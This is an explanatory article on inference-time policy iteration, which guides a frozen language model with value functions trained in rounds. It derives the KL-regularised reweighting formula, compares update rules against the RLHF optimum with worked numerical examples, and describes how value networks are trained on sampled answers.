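# Inference-time policy iteration for language models

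## The frozen model, its reward and its value function

Inference-time policy iteration is a method for improving a language model's answers without changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Developers usually improve a model by fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights. Inference-time policy iteration instead adjusts the next-token probabilities as the answer is generated. A second network, often much smaller, supplies the adjustment. Developers train this network in rounds, and from the second round on they use answers that the earlier adjustments helped to produce.

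Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Frozen LLMs by Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with summaries of Reddit posts. Their base model, the language model whose weights never change, is a 6.9-billion-weight model from the open Pythia family that had already been trained to summarise. They add two networks of about 1 billion weights each. One is a reward model, which takes a post with a finished summary and returns a single score. The other is a value function, which takes a post with an unfinished summary and predicts the score the finished summary will get. Suppose the model has written half a sentence and two continuations are likely, one of which tends to lead to a summary that misses the point of the post. The value function returns a lower number for that continuation, and the program shifts probability to the other one before it draws the next token.

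In the first round, the base model writes summaries unaided, the reward model scores them, and a value function is trained on the scored summaries. The base model then writes a new batch guided by that value function, a second value function is trained on the new batch, and so on. Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds. Their program compares short runs of tokens, called chunks, whereas the theory is stated for single tokens. The single-token version is easier to follow, so it comes first here.

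The reward model and the value function both turn text into a number, but the reward model is not suited to scoring unfinished text. It learns from finished answers, typically from pairs in which a person has marked the better one, so its score for half a summary has no clear meaning. An earlier method called ARGS applied the reward model to unfinished text anyway, and Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting token-level scores as inaccurate. The reward need not come from human preferences. Any rule that gives a finished answer one number can serve as the reward, and the procedure will push towards answers that score highly under that rule. In one experiment in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the reward was the logarithm of the answer's length as a fraction of 1,024 tokens.

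### Writing as a sequence of decisions

The method takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions so as to collect reward over time. Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a transition rule that gives the next state after each action, and rewards. For a language model the pieces are these:

- The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt together with the part of the answer written so far.
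- The action is the next token.
- The transition is certain: the next state is the old prefix with the new token on the end.
- The reward is zero at every step until the answer ends, and then it is the reward model's score.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The base model is therefore a policy. Combining it with a value function that changes its probabilities gives another policy, called the guided policy.

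Text generation is unusual in that the current prefix and the chosen token completely determine the next prefix. After a token is chosen, the only randomness is in the policy's later draws. By contrast, in a standard exercise from *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, a man who runs two car-rental sites decides each night how many cars to move between them. How many cars he has the next evening also depends on how many customers turn up, so the value of a move is an average over everything the customers might do.

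This has a convenient consequence. Reinforcement learning works with two kinds of value. The state value V(s) is the average total reward from state s onwards if a stated policy takes all the remaining actions. The action value Q(s, a) is the same average when the first action is a and the policy takes over afterwards. In general,

Q(s, a) = average over possible next states s′ of [ immediate reward + V(s′) ].

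For text, the immediate reward is zero before the end, and there is only one possible next state, the prefix s with the token a appended. The average has a single term, so

Q(s, a) = V(s + a).

The value of choosing a token equals the value of the prefix with that token added. This also holds for the last token if we define the value of a finished answer as its reward, as Mudgal and colleagues do.

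*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical reason to learn V instead of Q. A network that learned Q directly would have to treat each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary as a separate action, and existing methods for estimating Q do badly with so many. A network that learns V takes in text and outputs one number, however large the vocabulary. Using V requires more computation during generation, because comparing 20 candidate tokens means scoring 20 longer prefixes. In practice, programs score only the candidates to which the base model assigns high probability.

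A value is always defined for a particular policy. A half-written summary has a higher value if a better policy will finish it than if the base model will. This difference is easy to overlook in a single round of policy iteration, but it is the reason for running more than one round.

### Reweighting, and how far it moves the model

Given a value function, the guided policy follows from one formula. The program takes the probability that the current policy gives each token, multiplies it by exp(V/β), where V is the value of the prefix with that token added, and divides by the total so that the probabilities again sum to one:

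π′(a | s) = π(a | s) · exp( V(s + a) / β ) / Z(s).

Here π is the current policy, π′ the new one, and Z(s) the total. β controls how much the policy changes. A large β makes the multipliers nearly equal and leaves the policy almost as it was, while a small β lets differences in value dominate. (Han and colleagues multiply the value by β instead of dividing, and Mudgal and colleagues write λ for 1/β, so in their papers a larger β or λ means a larger change.) The formula solves an optimisation problem that trades reward against distance from the current policy.

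The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For one next-token choice it is the sum, over all tokens, of the new probability times the natural logarithm of the ratio of new to old. The unit is the nat. Take a prefix after which only two tokens are possible. The base model gives A a probability of 0.80 and B a probability of 0.20, and the value function predicts a final reward of 1 after A and 2 after B. With β = 1 the formula gives 0.595 for A and 0.405 for B. The KL divergence is then

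0.595 · ln(0.595 / 0.80) + 0.405 · ln(0.405 / 0.20) ≈ −0.176 + 0.285 ≈ 0.11 nats.

Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the old and new distributions in this example gives about 0.095. Other values of β change the example as follows.

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Average value | KL divergence from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
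| no reweighting | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.29 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.65 | 0.47 |

Each halving of β raises the average value and increases the divergence several-fold. Only the difference between the two values matters. If the predictions had been 101 and 102, both multipliers would have grown by the same factor, and dividing by Z(s) would have cancelled it. A value function therefore does harm if it ranks the candidates wrongly, but not if it is wrong by the same constant for all of them.

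Limiting the divergence is meant to preserve abilities of the base model that the reward does not measure, such as grammar and factual knowledge. Mudgal and colleagues use KL divergence as a proxy for damage to those abilities and for over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off or falls.

### The two halves of policy iteration

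The engineer Ronald Howard pioneered policy iteration to solve decision problems, long before language models existed. The method alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation computes the value of every state under the current policy. Policy improvement then builds a new policy that chooses actions with higher values. The new policy has new values, so evaluation starts again.

*Dynamic Programming* illustrates this with a 4-by-4 grid on which every move has a reward of −1 until the walker reaches one of two opposite corners. A walker who moves at random needs at least 14 moves on average from any other square. Evaluation computes these averages. Improvement then moves the walker to whichever neighbouring square has the lowest average, and the resulting policy needs at most three moves from any square. One pass reaches the best possible policy on this grid, but in general it guarantees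 only that the policy gets no worse.

That guarantee is the policy improvement theorem. Suppose that in every state, taking one step by the new policy and then returning to the old one gives at least as much reward on average as following the old policy throughout. Then following the new policy throughout also gives at least as much reward on average as following the old one. In the two-token example, one step of the reweighted policy with β = 1 raises the expected reward from 1.20 to 1.40, even if the base model writes everything after it. Reweighting always meets the theorem's condition when the values are exact, because it moves probability towards tokens with higher values. The theorem applies to the reward as defined, so it doesn't correct for flaws in the reward model.

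In the language-model version, evaluation consists of sampling answers from the current policy, scoring them and training a value function to predict the scores from the prefixes. Improvement applies the reweighting formula. This corresponds closely to classical policy iteration, but both steps differ from it. Classical evaluation visits every state, which is impossible when the states are all possible texts, so the value function has to generalise from a sample, and its errors can break the theorem's condition. Classical improvement is greedy and gives all the probability to the best action. Reweighting comes close to that only as β approaches zero. In the example above, a greedy step would put all the probability on token B, at a divergence of ln 5, about 1.6 nats. The textbook proof that policy iteration finishes in a finite number of steps assumes exact values and finitely many deterministic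 policies, so it does not apply to estimated values and soft changes. Zhang and colleagues prove a weaker result under extra assumptions.

### What stays frozen and what developers train

Inference-time policy iteration still involves training. Developers train value functions between rounds and before the system goes into use. The base model's weights stay fixed throughout, as does the reward model in the procedure Zhang and colleagues describe. Once the system is in use, the base model processes a user's prompt and the stored value functions adjust the probabilities, but no weights change. "Inference-time" refers to when the improvement is applied, since the improved policy never exists as a set of weights and has to be put together again for each token or chunk.

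"Frozen" also applies to the model only once the procedure starts. The summariser in the example had ordinary fine-tuning on summaries beforehand. The value function can be smaller than the base model or the same size. Zhang and colleagues used 7-billion-weight value functions with a 70-billion-weight base model, while Mudgal and colleagues started both networks from the same PaLM 2 model, so they were the same size.

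The token-by-token formula needs only next-token probabilities from the base model. The weights can stay private on a company's servers, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

### From one round to several

The first methods of this family stopped after one round. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the complete text would have some attribute, such as formality. At each step they multiplied the base model's probabilities by the classifier's and renormalised, which in their illustration favours "prefer" over "want". They justified this by Bayes' rule and used no reward or β. Controlled decoding (Mudgal and colleagues, preprint October 2023) put the same idea in terms of reinforcement learning and proved that the exponential formula solves a token-by-token trade-off between reward and KL divergence. In value augmented sampling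 (May 2024), Han and colleagues stopped at one round on purpose. They suspected that methods which train a policy and a value function in alternation do poorly because the value function is always fitted to a policy that has since changed, and because its errors feed back into the policy. They argued that if the base model needs only a small change, the base model's own value function is enough.

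Two groups disputed this in 2025. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) objected in a workshop paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Inference Time*, that earlier methods were "one-shot", and introduced Successive Policy Iterations. In June they published a fuller method, Iterative Reweight-then-Optimize, which is the one in the Reddit example. In March 2025, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) argued in *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding* that a value function trained only on the base model's answers is unreliable on the better answers that guidance is meant to reach. Liu's group presented its method, renamed Iterative Value Refinement, at the ACL conference in July 2026 in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

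The disagreement with Han and colleagues is partly about how much guidance changes the policy. Their argument assumes a small change, after which the base model's values are still nearly right. After a large change, the value function has to score prefixes that were rare in its training data. Even a perfect prediction of how the base model would finish the answer would be out of date, because the guided policy now finishes it. Another round of policy iteration addresses both problems, but the value function's training target then changes with the policy, which Han and colleagues wanted to avoid. Only one of the two networks changes, though, because the base model's weights stay fixed.

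## Choosing the target the rounds should reach

In the first round, the value function predicts rewards for the base model, because no other policy exists yet. From the second round on, developers choose whether to reweight the previous guided policy or the base model. They also choose whether to value a prefix by its expected reward alone or to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. One combination of these choices leads to the policy that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to fine-tune a model against a reward model, aims for. Another leads towards the highest reward the model can reach, however far that is from the base model.

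### Deriving the reweighting formula

Suppose a policy has to choose one of several options. Its current probability for option a is π(a), and the option has value V(a). We want new probabilities π′ that make the following quantity as large as possible:

F(π′) = average of V under π′ − β · KL(π′ ‖ π).

The double bar separates the new distribution from the old one. Written as a sum over the options, this is

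F(π′) = Σ π′(a) · [ V(a) − β ln( π′(a) / π(a) ) ].

Let π\* stand for the reweighted distribution, π\*(a) = π(a) · exp(V(a)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives V(a) = β ln( π\*(a) / π(a) ) + β ln Z. If we put this in place of V(a) in the sum, π cancels and two terms remain:

F(π′) = β ln Z − β · KL(π′ ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π′. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So F is largest when π′ equals π\*, where its value is β ln Z. In *Soft Policy Optimization*, Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive this identity for language models and identify it as a standard equation from variational inference in statistics, written in reinforcement learning notation.

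The earlier two-token example, with base probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 and values of 1 and 2, confirms it. With β = 1, keeping the base model gives F = 1.20. Choosing B every time gives 2 − 1.61 = 0.39. The reweighted policy gives 1.405 − 0.109, or about 1.30, which equals ln Z.

The derivation holds for any set of options, such as next tokens or whole answers. These two cases have different optima when the model generates several tokens in sequence.

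### The best policy over whole answers

RLHF makes the trade-off over whole answers. Its objective is the average reward of a finished answer minus β times the KL divergence between the new policy's distribution over answers and the base model's. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, point out that this divergence equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so it makes no difference whether we charge for the drift token by token or all at once. With whole answers as the options, and the reward r(y) as the value of answer y, the derivation gives the optimum directly:

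π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where π₀ is the base model.

No program can apply this formula as it stands, because it would have to score every possible answer. Generation needs next-token probabilities. The probability that π\* continues prefix s with token a is the total probability of all answers that begin with s and then a, divided by the total for all answers that begin with s. Working this out gives

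π\*(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · M(s + a) / M(s),

where M(s) is the average of exp(r/β) over the ways the base model might complete s. The quantity β ln M(s) is called the soft value of s. If we use soft values in place of V, the reweighting formula reproduces the RLHF optimum exactly, one token at a time. A fine-tuned model that reached the optimum of its objective would give every answer the same probability as a base model guided in this way.

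A small tree shows how much the soft value can differ from an ordinary average. The first token is A or B, and the base model gives each a probability of 0.5. After B the reward is always 1. After A the base model writes c with probability 0.9, for a reward of 0, or d with probability 0.1, for a reward of 4. The average reward after A is 0.4, so B is the better start on average. With β = 1, the soft value is ln(0.9 + 0.1·e⁴) = 1.85 after A and 1 after B. The optimum therefore favours A, with a probability of 0.70.

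A soft value always lies between the average reward and the best reward the base model can produce from that prefix. As Cohen and colleagues note, it approaches the average when β is very large and the maximum when β approaches zero. A policy that can depart from the base model can choose d, so the soft value of A accounts for that possibility and subtracts a penalty for the departure.

Cohen and colleagues also interpret the optimum using Bayes' rule. In their experiments, a program that passes its tests earns 0 and one that fails earns −1. When β is small, exp(r/β) is 1 for a pass and nearly 0 for a failure, so the optimum is close to the base model's distribution restricted to correct answers, which keep their original proportions. This should preserve the variety of correct answers, whereas a policy that only maximises reward can settle on one. Yang and Klein's classifier had the same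 kind of target. If the classifier is exact, multiplying the base model's probabilities by the classifier's yields the base model's distribution over texts that have the chosen attribute.

### What one round of controlled decoding optimises

Mudgal and colleagues apply the derivation to next tokens instead. They value a token by the average final reward when the base model writes everything after it. At each prefix, their objective weighs the advantage against the KL divergence at the next token. The advantage is how much the choice of token raises that average compared with leaving the choice to the base model. The base model's advantage is zero, so a policy has to depart from it to gain anything. They prove that the objective has exactly one maximum at every prefix, given by the reweighting formula with base-model values.

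In a remark after the theorem, the paper describes this token-by-token objective as more restrictive than the whole-answer objective behind RLHF. It still measures its results by whole-answer reward and KL divergence, which it says favours fine-tuning algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) that optimise the whole-answer trade-off directly.

The theorem holds for a single choice, but a program that uses the formula applies it at every token. The prediction it uses at the first token is based on the base model writing the rest, but the program then reweights the rest as well. One round of controlled decoding is therefore one step of policy improvement, applied at every prefix at once. It raises the expected reward but does not in general reach the RLHF optimum.

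In the tree, the base-model values are 0.4 after A and 1 after B, so round one lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.354. The value of a finished answer is its reward, so at the second token after A, round one compares a reward of 4 for d with 0 for the alternative and raises the probability of d from 0.1 to 0.858. This raises the guided policy's average reward after A to 3.43, which makes A the better branch even though the same round made A less likely.

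*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a smaller β does not fix this. In its example, the left branch of a tree always earns 0.1, while on the right branch the base model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.05. As β approaches zero, controlled decoding always goes left and earns 0.1, while the RLHF optimum always goes right and earns 1. The paper adds that controlled decoding can end up further from the base model if the base model rarely goes left. However, its KL figures count only the first choice. Over the whole answer, picking the rare continuation adds ln 20, about 3 nats, to the RLHF optimum's KL, so controlled decoding ends up further away only if the base model is less than a twentieth as likely to go left as right.

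Such reversals need rewards with more than two levels. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the base model succeeds from a prefix with probability p. The average value is then p, and M is 1 + p(exp(1/β) − 1). Both rise with p, so they rank the candidate tokens in the same order, and the two targets differ only in how strongly they favour one token over another. Compared with the optimum, average values favour the better token too strongly when success is common and too weakly when it is rare. For example, take β = 0.1, the usual setting in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, and two tokens after which the base model succeeds 50% and 25% of the time. The optimum multiplies the odds in favour of the better token by about 2, while average values multiply them by exp(2.5), or about 12. If the success rates are 2% and 1%, the optimum still multiplies the odds by about 2, but average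 values multiply them by only about 1.1.

Experiments on mathematics problems are consistent with this. Zhou and colleagues guided 8-billion-parameter Llama models with 1-billion-parameter value networks, once with base-model averages and once with soft values.

| Base model and test | Accuracy unguided | Accuracy, base-model averages | Accuracy, soft values | KL, base-model averages | KL, soft values |
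|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K (school word problems) | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3, MATH (competition problems) | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.7 |

Accuracy differs by one or two percentage points, but the divergence falls by half or more. The target may not account for all of these differences, because Zhou and colleagues' method also collects data in rounds and uses a different training loss. Both targets brought the model close to perfect accuracy on another task, finding a path through a star-shaped graph.

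### Three rules for later rounds

After round one, developers can sample answers from the guided policy and measure new values. The policy after t rounds is πₜ, and Vₜ is the average final reward if πₜ finishes the answer. Uₜ is the same average minus β times the KL divergence that πₜ will accumulate from the base model over the remaining tokens. The symbol ∝ means the program divides by the total afterwards.

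- Accumulating rule: πₜ₊₁(a | s) ∝ πₜ(a | s) · exp( Vₜ(s + a)/β )
- Replacing rule with plain values: πₜ₊₁(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp( Vₜ(s + a)/β )
- Replacing rule with KL-penalised values: πₜ₊₁(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp( Uₜ(s + a)/β )

In round one all three are the same, because the base model has no divergence from itself. They differ in round two, when the value after A in the tree is 3.43 and the value after B is still 1. The accumulating rule applies these values to the round-one probabilities, 0.354 and 0.646. The replacing rule with plain values applies them to the base probabilities, 0.5 and 0.5. The KL-penalised version first subtracts the guided policy's KL penalty from each value. After A, moving d from 0.1 to 0.858 gives a penalty of 1.58 nats, so U is 3.43 − 1.58 = 1.85. After B there is nothing left to choose, so the penalty is zero and U is 1.

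| Policy (β = 1) | Probability of A | Mean reward | KL from base (nats) | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Round one | 0.354 | 1.86 | 0.60 | 1.26 |
| Round two, accumulating | 0.862 | 3.58 | 2.25 | 1.32 |
| Round two, replacing, plain values | 0.919 | 3.24 | 1.87 | 1.37 |
| Round two, replacing, KL-penalised values | 0.701 | 2.71 | 1.19 | 1.51 |

The last column uses unrounded figures. The accumulating rule has the highest reward, and the KL-penalised rule has the highest reward minus KL, at 1.51. No policy can achieve a higher reward minus KL, because 1.51 is the soft value of the prompt, ln(0.5·e^1.85 + 0.5·e).

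More rounds widen the differences between the rules. The KL-penalised rule has reached the optimum and stays there. The replacing rule with plain values also stops changing, since another round would give the same values of 3.43 and 1, but its policy is wrong. It overrates A because 3.43 leaves out the 1.58 nats of divergence needed to get that reward. The accumulating rule keeps changing the policy. Round three raises its reward to 3.98 and its divergence to 2.93 nats, so reward minus KL falls to 1.05. In the limit it always writes A and then d, for a reward of 4 at a divergence of ln 20, or 3.00 nats, which is worse by the RLHF measure than stopping after round one.

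This is not a defect if reward is the only aim. Zhang and colleagues, who use the accumulating rule, aim to maximize expected reward, with no KL term in the objective. Their KL constraint limits how far each round's policy can move from the previous round's. Under extra assumptions, they prove convergence towards the maximum reward when β grows roughly as the square root of the round number. The growing β makes later steps smaller, but the sum of the steps is still unbounded, so β sets no fixed limit on the distance from the base model. In practice, stopping early limits that distance, and Zhang and colleagues find that two or three value functions are often enough.

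The accumulating rule also does well in the tree when we compare policies at equal divergence from the base model. We can find the best reward available at any given divergence by varying β in the RLHF objective. At 2.25 nats the best reward is 3.59, and the accumulating rule earns 3.58. At 1.87 nats it is 3.31, and the replacing rule with plain values earns 3.24. At 0.60 nats it is 2.03, and round one earns only 1.86. The second accumulating round is close to the optimum for a β of about 0.68, although the formula used a β of 1. So under the accumulating rule, the number of rounds and β together set the strength of the guidance. For the last token of an answer, two rounds at β = 1 have exactly the same effect as one round at β = 0.5. We can't tell from a tree with three possible answers whether the rule stays this close to the best trade-off on real text.

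The KL-penalised rule reaches the RLHF optimum by working backwards from the end of the answer. The value of a finished answer is its reward, so the choice of the last token is optimal after round one. The KL-penalised value of a prefix with one token left then equals its soft value, so the choice of the last two tokens is optimal after round two, and so on. With exact values and answers of at most H tokens, the rule therefore needs at most H rounds. This guarantee has little practical use for an answer of several hundred tokens, so the reason to use the rule is that each round improves the policy.

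*MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) proves that no round lowers the KL-penalised value of any choice in any state, provided that the values are exact, the base model never assigns zero probability, and rewards are bounded. The theorem is for a somewhat different setting, in which decisions go on forever and later rewards count for less. The paper also states that the rounds converge to the optimum, provided that the values converge to the optimal ones.

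Implementing the penalty takes little extra work. While the guided policy writes an answer, the program records each token's probability under the guided policy and under the base model. It sums the log ratios, multiplies by β and subtracts the result from the reward before training the next value function. Carleton and colleagues depart from their theorem in other ways. They change the penalty between rounds, set the strength of the reweighting separately, and reweight only the 15 most likely tokens. After four rounds on helpfulness, their guided model had about the same reward as a model fine-tuned with PPO (2.11 against 2.10) but nearly twice the divergence (33.2 against 17.8). On humour, the reward was equal and the divergence slightly lower. Even with the right target, errors in the value function or its use can still affect the result.

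### Relatives in earlier reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues derive the accumulating rule from trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015. The derivation starts from the fact that a new policy's improvement over the old one exactly equals the sum, over all steps, of the old policy's advantages for the new policy's choices, averaged over the states the new policy visits. Nobody can sample those states before the new policy exists, so TRPO averages over the states the old policy visits instead. It constrains the KL divergence between the two policies to keep the two sets of states similar, and β is the multiplier that enforces this constraint. The accumulating rule therefore penalises divergence from the previous policy to keep the approximation accurate for one policy update.

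Zhang and colleagues note that their algorithm reduces to the natural policy gradient, which Sham Kakade proposed in 2001, when β is constant. The natural gradient measures a step by how much the action probabilities change, rather than by how far the network's weights move, as ordinary gradient methods do. This suits a method that changes the probabilities and leaves the weights alone.

POLITEX, a 2019 algorithm by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, is closest in form to the accumulating rule. Each of its policies chooses an action with probability proportional to the exponential of the summed value estimates of all earlier policies. The accumulating rule multiplies the same kind of exponential by the base model's probabilities, whereas POLITEX starts from a uniform distribution over actions.

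Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (Abdolmaleki et al., 2018) also multiplies the current policy by an exponential of its values. It then trains the policy network to imitate the result, so the network's weights capture the effect of the old value function, which is no longer needed. A frozen model's weights can't change, so an accumulating guided policy has to keep the value function from every round.

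Summing the value functions may reduce the effect of estimation errors. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard et al., 2020) analyses a related algorithm, approximate value iteration, and shows that penalising KL divergence from the previous policy amounts to averaging the value estimates across rounds. Estimation errors then partly cancel instead of building up. After t rounds, the accumulating policy is likewise the base model reweighted by the average of t value functions, with β divided by t. Averaging also has a drawback, because early value functions describe policies that have since been replaced. In the tree, the round-one value of 0.4 for A still counts in round two and keeps the probability of A at 0.862, whereas the newest values alone would give 0.919.

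The replacing rule with KL-penalised values has a different precursor. Carleton and colleagues compare it to soft policy iteration, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2018 for problems such as robot control. Here, a penalty for departing from the base model takes the place of that method's bonus for acting randomly, but the proofs are otherwise nearly the same.

Developers need not choose strictly between the two references. Brown and colleagues analyse an objective for fine-tuning that penalises distance from both. Let β be the weight on distance from the base model and κ the weight on distance from the previous policy. The same derivation as before gives

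πₜ₊₁ ∝ πₜ^(κ/(κ+β)) · π₀^(β/(κ+β)) · exp( Uₜ/(κ+β) ).

With κ = 0, the combined rule is the replacing rule. With no penalty on distance from the base model, it becomes the accumulating rule, and κ plays the role of β. Between these extremes, each round multiplies the influence of old value functions by κ/(κ+β), so they fade. If the rounds converge, they converge to the RLHF optimum for β, and κ affects only the speed. Brown and colleagues show that a fine-tuning method based on value regression has this effect implicitly when each update moves the values only part of the way towards the new estimates. For a frozen model, the combined rule would allow small steps towards a fixed target, but the program would still have to evaluate older value functions until they had faded enough to drop.

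### Why anyone iterates

The soft value seems to make later rounds unnecessary, because M(s) is an average over the base model's completions. A developer could sample completions from the base model, score them, average exp(r/β) and take the logarithm to get the optimal guidance after one round. Zhou and colleagues build their method on this result, which they credit to earlier work. They train a network to predict the whole distribution of final rewards under the base model, which lets them compute the soft value for any β without retraining. The result requires that a prefix and a token together determine the next prefix. In the car-rental problem, using the same average would mean assuming that the manager could choose a night of lucky demand.

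The obstacle is estimating the soft value from samples. Suppose a good completion has probability 0.001 under the base model. Sixteen samples miss it with probability 0.999¹⁶, or 98.4%, and a developer needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Missing it causes a large error because the exponential gives rare high rewards most of the weight. If the good completion earns 8, everything else earns 0 and β is 1, the true soft value is 1.38. An estimate from 16 samples is usually 0, but it is 5.23 if the good completion appears once. A neural network can pool information from similar prefixes, but it can't learn about successes missing from its training data.

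A second difficulty, raised by Liu and colleagues, is that guided generation reaches prefixes that are rare in the base model's answers. Zhou and colleagues address this without changing the target. In each round, the guided policy writes an answer up to a random point, and the base model finishes it. The prefixes then come from the policy that developers will use, while the rewards still come from the base model's completions. Good endings also become easier to find. If the completion with probability 0.001 has two halves with probability 0.032 each, and the guided policy has already written the first, 16 base-model samples will all miss the second about 60% of the time.

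If the values are KL-penalised, letting the guided policy finish the answers as well can also reduce the number of samples needed to estimate them, because at the optimum every completion of a given prefix has the same penalised reward. In the tree, the optimal policy writes d after A with probability 0.858, for a penalised reward of 4 − ln(0.858/0.1) = 1.85, and c with probability 0.142, for a penalised reward of 0 − ln(0.142/0.9) = 1.85. One sample from the optimal policy is therefore enough to measure the soft value, whereas averaging exponentials over base-model samples might take thousands. If the policy has not reached the optimum, its average penalised reward is too low by β times the KL divergence between that policy and the optimum, which follows from the identity in the derivation. Each round that brings the policy closer to the optimum therefore reduces the error in the next round's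 training data.

The number of useful rounds depends on the task. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a second round raised validation accuracy from 82.3% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 67.4% to 68.5% on MATH, and they saw no major gain after that. The base models already solved a good share of these problems. Carleton and colleagues stopped after one round for summarisation, two for humour, three for harmlessness and four for helpfulness.

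In Zhou and colleagues' version, the training target is the base model's reward distribution in every round, and only the prefixes change. This avoids the moving target that Han and colleagues objected to, but the network still has to estimate rare rewards from endings generated by the base model. Using KL-penalised values from guided answers eases that problem, but the target then moves until the policy converges.

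## Training a value function on sampled answers

The average reward and the soft value both depend on every continuation a model might write after a prefix. Nobody can list them all, so developers estimate both quantities from a sample.

### From prompts to labelled prefixes

The data step has four parts:

1. Choose prompts like the ones the guided model will face. For an instruction-following task, Liu and colleagues used 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset.
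2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy. Liu's group sampled four.
3. Score every finished answer with the reward model.
4. Label every prefix of an answer with that answer's final score.

Suppose two summaries of the same post both begin "The writer wants" and then differ. The reward model scores one 3 and the other 1. The shared opening appears in the training data twice, labeled 3 once and 1 once, so the best single prediction for it is 2. Each longer prefix appears once, labeled with its own summary's score.

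This labelling produces many training examples from each score. In the UltraFeedback experiment, 40,000 answers of at most 1,024 tokens could supply up to 41 million labelled prefixes from only 40,000 scores. Prefixes of the same answer share a label, so they are not independent evidence, but training on them can still improve accuracy. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, the base model takes over each answer at a random point. Training on every prefix from that point on, instead of only the first, raised the guided model's validation accuracy from 80.5% to 82.3% on GSM8K and from 64.5% to 67.4% on MATH. The extra prefixes add little computation, because the network can make a prediction at every position in one pass over the answer.

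The value network is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of next-token probabilities. Han and colleagues trained only this layer and some low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the pretrained weights.

### Why noisy labels give the average

The simplest loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the final score, summed over the prefixes of each answer:

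L = average over sampled answers y of Σₜ ( V(sₜ) − r(y) )².

Zhang and colleagues and Liu's group both train a value function on sampled answers. Mudgal and colleagues do the same in one of their two variants, CD-FUDGE, which adapts Yang and Klein's classifier to numerical rewards.

A single label can be far from the value it stands in for. In the earlier tree, the base model earns 0 after A with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1. The average is 0.4, but every label is either 0 or 4. Squared error copes with this because of a simple identity. If the rewards after a prefix have mean m and variance σ², the expected loss of a prediction v is

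average of (v − r)² = (v − m)² + σ².

The variance does not depend on v, so the loss is smallest when v equals the mean. After A, the variance is 1.44, so predicting the mean of 0.4 gives an expected loss of 1.44, while predicting 1 gives 1.80. Even a perfect value function therefore has a loss well above zero, and a high training loss may come from unpredictable rewards rather than a poor network.

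Training by gradient descent relies on the same fact. The update from one label is proportional to V(s) − r(y), so the average update is proportional to V(s) − m, the same update the exact value would give. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity assumptions, stochastic gradient descent on the noisy labels converges to a stationary point of the loss with exact values. The gradient is zero at a stationary point, but for a neural network this does not guarantee the best possible fit.

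The network learns the mean reward for whichever policy wrote the answers, at the settings that policy used. Han's and Liu's groups both sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which shifts probability towards the more likely tokens, so their first-round values describe the base model at that temperature. If people or another model wrote the answers, the network would learn how well those writers finish a text.

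Most long prefixes occur only once in the data, so the network has to average over similar prefixes to reduce the noise in the labels. Carleton and colleagues reduce this noise directly by stopping answers at random points, sampling several endings from each point and using the average score of the endings as the label. With four endings after A, the variance of the label falls from 1.44 to 0.36. Sampling four separate answers to the prompt would not reduce the variance for late prefixes, because separate answers rarely share more than their first few tokens.

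### Labels from the network's own predictions

Mudgal and colleagues' other variant, CD-Q, uses the final score only at the end of an answer. Before the end, the value of a prefix under the base model must equal the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. This is a Bellman equation, and CD-Q turns it into a loss:

The value function V is trained by minimizing a loss L, which is the average over sampled answers of ½ Σₜ (V(sₜ) − vₜ)². Here sₜ is the text up to step t, and vₜ is the target for its value. At the end of an answer y, the target is the reward r(y). Before the end, it is the expected value after the next token a, with a drawn from the base model π₀, so vₜ = Σₐ π₀(a | sₜ) · V(sₜ + a).

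During each update, the program holds the label vₜ fixed and moves the prediction towards it. Using a network's own predictions as labels is called bootstrapping.

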